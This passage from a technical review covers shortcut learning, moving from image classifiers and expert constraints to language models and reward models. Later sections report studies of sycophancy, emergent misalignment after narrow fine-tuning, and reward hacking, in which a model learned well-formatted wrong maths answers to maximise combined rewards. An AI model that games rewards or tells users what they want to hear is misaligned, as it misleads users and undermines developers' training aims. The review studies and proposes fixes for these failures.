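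*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when the data contain two shortcuts and the developer has labels for only one. Each image in its UrbanCars dataset is a composite of a car, a background and another object beside the car. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95 per cent of cars have a background that matches their type, and, independently, 95 per cent have a matching object, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car. Both cues are misleading in only 0.25 per cent of training images.

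The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls on unusual images, compared with images distributed like the training data. A negative number means accuracy rose. "Equal groups" means discarding images until every group is the same size as the smallest.

| Method | Shortcut labels used | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
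| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Equal groups | Background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Equal groups | Object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With labels for one shortcut, every method made the drop for the other shortcut 1.2 to 3.9 times as large as it was with ordinary training. But they all reduced the drop on the hardest images, where both cues mislead.

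Inferring the labels didn't solve the problem. EIIL, a method that infers groups from a partly trained model, suppressed a different shortcut depending on how long that model had trained. After one pass through the data, the partly trained model relied mainly on the background, and the corrected model had drops of 4.2 points for backgrounds and 24.7 for objects. After two passes, the drops were 21.5 and 6.8.

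Li and colleagues also found an unsuspected shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. Training a network to rely less on texture increased the watermark's benefit to the carton class from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so this increase amounts to three pictures and is much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results.

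*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explained the effect with a linear model. A cue that agrees with the label with probability ρ adds ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) to the score when it points to the right label and subtracts it when it points to the wrong one. The model is right when the total is positive. Suppose the car itself is a 90 per cent reliable cue, worth 2.2, and the background and object are each 95 per cent reliable, worth 2.9 each. The table gives the score when the car itself points to the right label.

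| Image | No shortcut suppressed | Object suppressed | Both suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual background | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Unusual object | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Both unusual | −3.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 |

Suppressing the object makes the model fail on unusual backgrounds, because a helpful object had been offsetting the misleading background. Alavi proved that suppressing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, although it can lower accuracy in particular groups. An expert doesn't need to list every shortcut, as long as the real evidence outweighs the unlisted ones combined.

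The same pattern appeared in real photographs. Alavi added a watermark as a second shortcut to images like those in Waterbirds. Suppressing only the background lowered accuracy on images with an unusual watermark from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 per cent. Suppressing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2 per cent. In another test, pictures of cats and dogs contained eight planted shortcuts. Training against four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading, so the network had not learned to ignore shortcuts in general.

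Li and colleagues' remedy is to train a separate last layer for each shortcut, using images edited to disrupt that shortcut. Another classifier sets how much weight each layer gets on a new image. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. But the developer must still know what the shortcuts are.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanation tools can reveal an unknown shortcut. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To confirm that a model relied on the planted signal, they added it to images from other classes and checked that more than 85 per cent of predictions switched to the class where it had been planted.

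Heat maps usually highlighted the tag when it was present, but they also did so for models that ignored it. On hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to a perfect explanation (1 is identical) was 0.65 to 0.81 for models that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for models that didn't. A heat map also can't highlight the tag in an image that doesn't contain it. A second tool, TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, detected the tag and stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur.

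The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a classifier that relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three tools. The tools may have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. When the researchers warned participants about possible spurious signals, the median fell to 2 with TCAV and stayed at 3 with the other tools.

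*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation tools may be effective after all. Its test compares explanations from models with and without a spurious signal, but a developer who doesn't suspect such a signal usually won't have both models.

A model's mistakes may be a better place to look for shortcuts. Alavi's method uses a vision-language model to describe images that a classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and compares them with images classified correctly and confidently. A language model proposes possible shortcuts from the differences, and the method tests each one by editing images and measuring the change in the classifier's score. The method identified the background in Waterbirds and both shortcuts in UrbanCars. It proposed the same edits without any labels, using images where confidence was low or where two models trained from different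 seeds disagreed.

Correcting the shortcuts was harder. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0 to 94.1 per cent when the method could choose from a library of exact edits that included the right ones, but only to 72.0 per cent when a program had to generate the edits. On CelebA, generated edits gave no improvement.

The choice of test also affects which shortcuts are found. With eight shortcuts in the cat and dog pictures, changing one rarely changed the predicted class because the other seven outweighed it. Counting changed predictions revealed no shortcuts with three of the five seeds, while measuring the change in the score revealed all eight.

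### False statements under hard and soft constraints

Suppose the label y equals an input x with variance 1, and an expert wrongly says that x is irrelevant. A hard constraint fixes its weight w at 0, which gives a squared error of 1 however much data there is. A soft constraint that adds λw² to the summed loss over n examples gives, on average,

w = n/(n + λ).

If λ is 10, the weight on the data is 0.5 with 10 examples and 0.99 with 990, so adding data gradually corrects the expert's error. If the developer averages the loss over the examples instead of summing it, the weight stays at 1/(1 + λ) and adding data doesn't correct the error.

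This protection disappears if the training data contain an exact copy of x, because even a tiny penalty then moves all the weight to the copy, as in the two-weight example.

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much false hard constraints reduce performance on five credit datasets. He trained XGBoost models with the expected directions and then with every direction reversed. The table shows the percentage loss in AUC compared with an unconstrained model for four of the datasets.

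| Dataset | Features constrained | Expected directions | Reversed directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 6 of 10 | 0.2 | 21.2 |
| Lending Club | 3 of 8 | 0.1 | 9.7 |
| Taiwan credit cards | 9 of 23 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| German credit | 4 of 20 | 1.1 | 2.5 |

Held-out data clearly showed the error in the larger datasets, but in the German data, which had only 300 test cases, the drop in performance was not statistically significant. Expert knowledge is most useful on small datasets, but a wrong direction is also hardest to notice there. A flat response satisfies a constraint in either direction, so reversing a constraint should in principle hurt performance no more than deleting the feature.

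These results don't show the error rate at which the benefit disappears, because even the expected directions did not improve AUC on these four datasets. Koklev also reversed all the directions at once, whereas a real expert would more likely get one or two wrong.

The effect of imprecise masks is harder to assess. Ghitu and colleagues measured how much a model's slopes can vary in the marked region, relative to the rest of the image. With the exact masks of Decoy MNIST, their interval-bound method reduced this ratio from 1.50 to 0.02. On the skin lesions, whose masks they describe as noisy and partial, it fell only from 0.93 to 0.84. But the ratio didn't fall at all on the diseased leaves, so mask quality may not be the main reason for the smaller reduction.

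### How many wrong labels are too many?

In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) changed a varying share of the nuisance labels at random, then retrained the last layer of a network with extra weight on small groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, and its last column shows the results of retraining without reweighting.

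| Dataset | No errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | No reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.1 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 78.7 | 44.3 |
| MultiNLI | 74.3 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 65.5 |
| Coloured digits | 95.2 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| Waterbirds | 90.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 87.4 |

On MultiNLI, most of the benefit was gone at a 10 per cent error rate, and all of it at 15 per cent. On CelebA, a large benefit remained at 20 per cent, but much of it did not depend on the nuisance labels. Balancing only the two hair-colour classes gave 73.9 per cent, so the nuisance labels' contribution fell from about 12 points to 5. Errors had no effect on Waterbirds because the retraining images already had balanced backgrounds.

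A few labelling errors can do so much damage because most of the mislabelled examples come from the large groups. Suppose two minority groups each make up 1 per cent of the data, two majority groups each make up 49 per cent, and 5 per cent of the nuisance labels are wrong. Each group labelled as a minority then contains 0.95 per cent of the data from the true minority and 2.45 per cent from a mislabelled majority. If the developer gives the four labelled groups equal weight, each true minority gets only 7 per cent of the total weight, instead of the 25 per cent it would get with correct labels. In Stromberg and colleagues' theoretical model, the benefit of equalising the groups shrinks steadily as the error rate rises and reaches zero when half the labels are wrong.

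Another method inferred the minority examples from a simple model's mistakes. It scored 83.5 per cent on CelebA and 68.5 per cent on MultiNLI, better than reweighting did with 5 per cent of labels wrong on CelebA and 10 per cent wrong on MultiNLI. Choosing the settings still required a set of correctly labelled examples.

A more damaging error occurs when an edit meant to change the background also changes the bird, because the image keeps a label that is now false. Alavi calculated that the linear model can tolerate such errors in up to about 9 per cent of edits if the bird itself is a 99 per cent reliable cue and one 90 per cent reliable shortcut remains unsuppressed. If no shortcut remains, the limit is 50 per cent.

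On the photographs with backgrounds and watermarks, the limits on wrong edits were lower because one class was much rarer than the other. When Alavi suppressed only the background, making 5 per cent of the edits wrong reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent, slightly below that of ordinary training. His revised theory put the limit at 3 per cent with only the background suppressed and 21 per cent with both the background and the watermark suppressed.

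A developer can check a sample of edits by hand, but confirming a low error rate takes many checks. If 50 out of 50 edits are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it is below 3 per cent takes about 99 correct edits in a row.

### True statements that remove good evidence

In the kidney records, the timing of laboratory tests reflects what clinicians suspect as well as ward routine. The interval between two tests also helps show how quickly a blood value is changing. An expert may be right that the hour of a test is not a property of the kidney, but deleting every timestamp for that reason removes this information.

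Suppose a timing signal equals s + r, where s is the severity of the illness and r is ward routine. Both have variance 1 and are independent, and the model must predict s. The best prediction is half the signal, with a squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for a model without the signal. If routine at another hospital has variance v, the error of the model that uses the signal becomes 0.25 + 0.25v, so deleting the signal helps only if v is greater than 3. It may be better to keep the intervals between tests and remove only the time of day.

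Suppressing shortcuts can greatly reduce accuracy when the legitimate evidence is weak. In Alavi's cat and dog pictures with four planted shortcuts, ordinary training reached 99.2 per cent accuracy on data like the training set but had a worst-group accuracy of zero. Suppressing all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9 per cent, but this network can reach only about 73 per cent accuracy from the animals alone. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, show that penalties can suppress causal features along with the spurious ones.

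Expert statements that are each plausible can together exclude useful models. On the fifth dataset, which covers Polish bankruptcies, Koklev constrained 41 of 64 financial ratios. AUC fell by 2.0 to 2.9 per cent, and the squared error of the predicted probabilities rose by about 13 per cent. Koklev suggests that there were too many constraints for the amount of data. Some of the constraints probably also had the wrong direction for these data. A monotonicity constraint applies with all other ratios held fixed, and a ratio that predicts bankruptcy in the expected direction by itself may predict it in the opposite direction when dozens of related ratios are fixed.

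### Collecting statements and handling disagreement

Experts can get the direction of a monotone relationship wrong, even though *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* (2012) describes such relationships as natural for them to specify. The prostate cancer study kept only directions on which most of its five clinicians agreed. If each clinician were right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority would be right 94 per cent of the time. Across the study's nine features, there would still be a 42 per cent chance of at least one wrong direction. Clinicians with similar training may also make the same mistakes, which would make a majority less reliable than this calculation suggests.

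Koklev chose the direction of each constraint using economic reasoning, published research and the training data, and checked that higher values of each feature meant what he assumed. He left features unconstrained when the evidence was mixed, and gives age as an example because its effect on credit risk is often U-shaped. Checking directions against the training data can catch careless errors, but in the pneumonia records it would have supported the wrong direction for asthma.

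Experts may disagree because they have different patients in mind. If a treatment helps younger patients and harms older ones, neither direction of effect is right for everyone, and the developer should leave the feature unconstrained or let its direction depend on age. If the experts disagree about the same patients, the developer can use a weak penalty, which allows the model to learn the direction from the data when there is enough evidence. When there isn't, the developer can train one model for each opinion and compare them on a few labelled examples from the new setting, as Kostin and colleagues did with competing sets of features.

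## Do these techniques work for language models and the reward models that train them?

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Expert knowledge is harder to apply to such a model than to one trained on a table of patient records, partly because a property such as gender can show up in names, pronouns and job titles throughout a text. The desired behaviour is also broader than a single label such as "pneumonia", since a good answer has to be true, relevant and clear.

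Much of the training therefore relies on a reward model, a second network that scores answers. People or other models compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the reward model learns a score r for each answer such that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B).

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. People tend to prefer longer answers, so a reward model can learn to use length as a proxy for quality. It can learn to reward neat formatting or flattery in the same way.

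Reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference into a very strong one. If the penalty has strength β, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales. Suppose a short and a long answer are equally good and equally likely at first, but the long one gets a reward 0.5 higher. The reward model predicts that people would prefer the long answer 62 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, the ideal trained model gives it 99 per cent of the time. The training itself causes a distribution shift, because it moves the language model towards answers that may have been rare in the reward model's data.

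Nearly all the experiments below used open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

### Rewriting the text at test time

Developers can reduce reliance on a known shortcut without retraining the model. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use a second model to rewrite each input once for every value of the shortcut. For a biography, this gives one version about a man and one about a woman. The language model classifies both, and the method averages its predictions:

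f(x) = Σ_s w_s × prediction(x rewritten with shortcut value s).

If the weights don't depend on the original gender and the rewriting is perfect, the result can't depend on that gender either. Veitch and colleagues defined this property as counterfactual invariance.

Suppose 95 per cent of the attorneys in the training data are men and 95 per cent of the paralegals are women. Suppose also that a biography's content, apart from gender, makes "paralegal" 80 per cent likely, or odds of 4 to 1. A model that has learned the correlation multiplies these odds by 19 if the biography describes a woman and divides them by 19 if it describes a man. It therefore gives the female version of the biography a probability of 98.7 per cent and the male version 17.4 per cent. The plain average of the two is 58 per cent, which is below the correct 80. But the average still ranks biographies correctly, because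 it always rises with the strength of the evidence other than gender.

The ideal weights are the probabilities of each gender given the rest of the content, here 0.77 for a woman and 0.23 for a man, which give exactly 80 per cent. Matton and colleagues estimate these weights from how probable the language model finds each rewritten text. The estimates can be wrong, so their full method, Select-CTTA, first runs three checks on unlabelled test data. It uses equal weights if the shortcut hardly affects predictions, if one version gets most of the weight almost every time, or if the weights don't vary with the content as they should.

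The researchers tested six models on distinguishing attorneys from paralegals and on judging whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct when the user had added an opinion, such as "I think this solution is incorrect". They fine-tuned the models on data in which the shortcut correlated strongly with the label, then reversed the correlation in the test. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. "Whole text" means that fine-tuning covered the input as well as the answer.

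| Method | Maths, whole text | Occupation, whole text | Maths, answer only | Occupation, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Contextual calibration for each shortcut value | 0.111 | 0.933 | 0.430 | 0.890 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Weights from the model | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.654 | 0.814 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
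| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.945 |

Contextual calibration corrects a prediction using the model's response to an input with no real content. It matched the rewriting methods on one occupation test but failed on mathematics. The model's own weights worked best after training on the whole text. This makes sense because the other kind of fine-tuning doesn't teach the model how common each type of text is.

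Averaging can't restore an ability that the model never learned. After answer-only training on mathematics, Select-CTTA performed well below the model trained on balanced data, probably because a model that could copy the user's opinion had little reason to learn to check solutions. Removing the shortcut also hurt performance when the correlation held in the test. After whole-text training, AUROC on mathematics was 0.961 without correction and 0.725 with Select-CTTA.

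Without any fine-tuning, the models scored 0.113 on the mathematics test in which most opinions were wrong, so they already tended to agree with the user. Select-CTTA raised this to 0.609, and the best earlier method reached 0.552. Anyone applying the method must know the shortcut and all its values, and be able to edit it without changing the rest of the text. The opinions were single sentences and simple to edit, but the biographies needed one commercial model to rewrite them and another to check the result.

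### Asking for the same answer with and without a cue

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, such as by agreeing with a wrong answer. Consistency training treats it as a response to an irrelevant cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues compared two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model answers a plain question. The developer then adds a cue such as "I like answer A" and fine-tunes the model to give its earlier answer. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead penalises the squared difference between the network's internal states with and without the cue, measured at the words after the cue that both prompts share.

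The first three columns of results show how often the models resisted a wrong suggestion. The last three show accuracy on the same kind of questions, from the MMLU test of general knowledge, without any suggestion. All values are percentages.

| Model | Resisted, before | Resisted, BCT | Resisted, ACT | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, BCT | Accuracy, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
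| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

Both versions helped the Gemma models by about 10 to 15 points. The gain was much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only commercial model, which already resisted most suggestions. Using the model's own answers as targets mattered a lot. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5, a much older model, its accuracy fell to 66.4 per cent.

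These tests used only wrong suggestions, but users are sometimes right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT and two newer versions, then tested correct suggestions as well (*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*). On questions that the models otherwise got wrong, training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. Across the four methods, the drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

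This follows from the training objective, since a model that ignores the cue completely has the lowest loss under all four methods. Whether it is a fault depends on the users, because a guesser's suggestion is a nuisance factor but a specialist's may be the best evidence available. Gupta and colleagues tried BCT targets that depended on whether the cue was correct, but this mostly made the training less effective.

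The position of the cue also mattered. All the training cues came before the question, and in the test each method removed at least 80 per cent of the harmful influence of cues in that position. When the cue came after the answer options, ACT and a related method that matches attention patterns removed only 14 to 28 per cent.

Gupta and colleagues then looked inside the networks for the cues' remaining influence. Attention heads are the parts of a network that move information between words, and earlier work had identified a few that carry cues to the answer. Resetting these heads to the values they would have without a cue corrected between 60 and 91 per cent of the errors that cues still caused. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 per cent. Training had therefore weakened the trained cue's effect without removing the pathway that carries cues in general.

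A model can also seem more resistant to cues than it is. After training with one of the newer methods, Gemma answered D to 54 per cent of questions that had no cue. This matters because a model that always answers D will appear to resist every cue towards A, B or C.

Sycophancy in a longer conversation may need a separate remedy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 checkpoints from five families of models. Abandoning an answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but present in every model afterwards. When the user named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up confident answers as often as uncertain ones. This suggests that they were not treating the objection as evidence, because a model that did so would give up its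 confident answers less often.

### Limiting what fine-tuning teaches

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. This is a form of underspecification, because both "write insecure code" and "be malicious" fit the examples.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares several ways to favour the narrower lesson. One is a soft constraint that penalises the model when its predictions move away from those of the original model. Another uses persona vectors, which are directions in the network's internal representation that correspond to traits such as malice. This method adds the direction during fine-tuning, whereas linear concept removal would delete it. Training then does not have to change the weights as much to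 produce the trait, and the direction is left out when the model is in use. A simpler defence mixes safe examples into the training data.

Persona vectors and mixing were the most effective, reducing emergent misalignment by about 95 per cent on average. The study recommends mixing in carefully selected safety data. It also warns that applying the penalty to every customer's fine-tuning might give disappointing results on unusual tasks, where the model has to move away from its original behaviour.

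A model that rarely gives misaligned answers to standard questions may still give them to other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested data mixing, later corrective training, and fine-tuning with prompts that offer another explanation for the bad examples. Some of the resulting models gave no misaligned answers in standard evaluations but did so when the prompt resembled the original bad examples. All three methods still reduced misalignment in those contexts. The study didn't test persona vectors, so it is unclear whether they have the same limitation.

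### Taking length out of the reward

Shortcuts in a reward model affect every language model that trains on it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training fits the sum of the two to human preferences and adds

|correlation of the quality output with length| − correlation of the length output with length.

A further penalty keeps the weights of the two outputs at right angles. The length output captures the part of people's choices that length explains, and the developer discards it before reinforcement learning. Unlike an ordinary auxiliary target, it serves only to keep the main output from relying on length.

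On test data, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy in predicting human preferences fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent. The results are less favourable when the pairs are split by length.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when they preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
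| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

People preferred the longer answer in 66 per cent of pairs. The ordinary reward model did so in about 78 per cent and ODIN in about 73 per cent, as calculated from the table. The overall correlation can still be near zero, probably because it pools answers to different questions, while the accuracies compare two answers to the same question.

For most answer lengths, GPT-4 judged the answers of language models trained with ODIN to be better than those of models trained with ordinary reward models. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred those from the ODIN-trained models. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

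### Describing quality instead of listing shortcuts

ODIN requires the developer to name the shortcut. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), instead uses a language model to list the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy. The language model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

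Rewriting may also change length or style, so Crome adds pairs that should tie. It takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question, which makes both useless whatever their style. With d as the difference between their scores, the loss is

−½ [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)].

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

The table shows how often reward models based on Gemma 2 9B chose the better answer in RewardBench, a standard test. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

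| Reward model | All tasks | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome also did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of edit that change the wording or add irrelevant material without changing the meaning. But its accuracy still fell by 19.8 per cent on the edited data, compared with 21.5 per cent for RRM. Crome was therefore only slightly less sensitive to irrelevant changes, and most of its advantage on the edited data came from being more accurate in general.

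To measure answer quality, the researchers generated 32 answers to each question and selected the one each reward model scored highest. GPT-4 rated Crome's selection better in 44.8 per cent of cases and the ordinary model's better in 21.9 per cent, and the rest were ties. GPT-4 is biased towards long answers, so this comparison can't rule out that Crome also favours length.

When a reward is a weighted sum of scores for named behaviours, the developer can also constrain the signs of the weights. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted such a reward to a language model's judgements under written principles. Sycophancy received a positive weight, although the principles discouraged it. The researchers then fitted a version that ruled out positive weights for undesirable behaviours and negative weights for desirable ones. As with asthma in the pneumonia data, such a constraint may stop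 the reward from encouraging sycophancy without making the reward discourage it.

Sycophancy may be harder to remove than length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where each model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. All five showed statistically significant sycophancy once the user made a suggestion, although the four newer models showed much less than the oldest. The study classes sycophancy among the biases that resist simple linear corrections, because it lies along the same internal direction as the useful signal.

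### When a penalty moves the problem elsewhere

When data contains two shortcuts, as in UrbanCars, suppressing one can increase a model's reliance on the other. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with a standard reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token in the answer. Answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. In training without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. One possible reason is that removing expressions of doubt is an easy way to shorten an answer.

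Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set, because reinforcement learning may train the language model to produce answers unlike those in the set. The same limit applies to ODIN's low correlation with length on test data, though its developers also examined the language models they trained.

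The researchers reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to confirm that the correction worked. They recommend testing a correction on the answers of at least two language models after optimisation, and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

### When an extra reward becomes the shortcut

Developers often add rewards for desirable properties such as correct formatting. Even when each reward is valid by itself, it can steer training away from the main goal. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the required format and a suitable length, each worth up to 1 point. Between training steps 35 and 40, the model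 learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which raised the average total reward from 1.45 to 1.97 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.26 to 0.09.

A wrong answer that follows both formatting rules earns 2 points, whereas a correct answer that breaks both earns only 1. The training algorithm, GRPO, then makes it hard for the model to regain accuracy. It generates eight answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight are wrong but well formatted, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. If every answer had the same independent chance of being correct, the fall in accuracy would reduce the share of groups with at least one correct answer from 91 to 53 per cent.

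The researchers address this by adjusting the weights during training, giving more weight to rewards that lag behind the others, vary widely or have stopped improving. The table gives average scores out of 100 on three mathematics tests. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that rescales each reward separately, and PPO is an older algorithm.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
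| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| GRPO, accuracy weighted double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| GDPO, adaptive weights | 57.2 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| PPO, equal weights | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| PPO, adaptive weights | 57.8 | 49.3 | 59.4 |

With GRPO and equal weights, training made the model much worse at mathematics. Doubling the weight on accuracy recovered less than half of the drop. Under the doubled weight, a correct answer that breaks both rules gets the same reward as a wrong answer that follows them. With the other two algorithms, equal weights lowered accuracy by only two to three points, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the training algorithm.

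The same thing happened with rewards for correctness and for citing sources. On a set of questions that need long explanations, equal weights raised Llama 3.1 8B's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness score from 21.7 to 14.8. Adaptive weights raised both, to 77.0 for citations and 65.3 for correctness.
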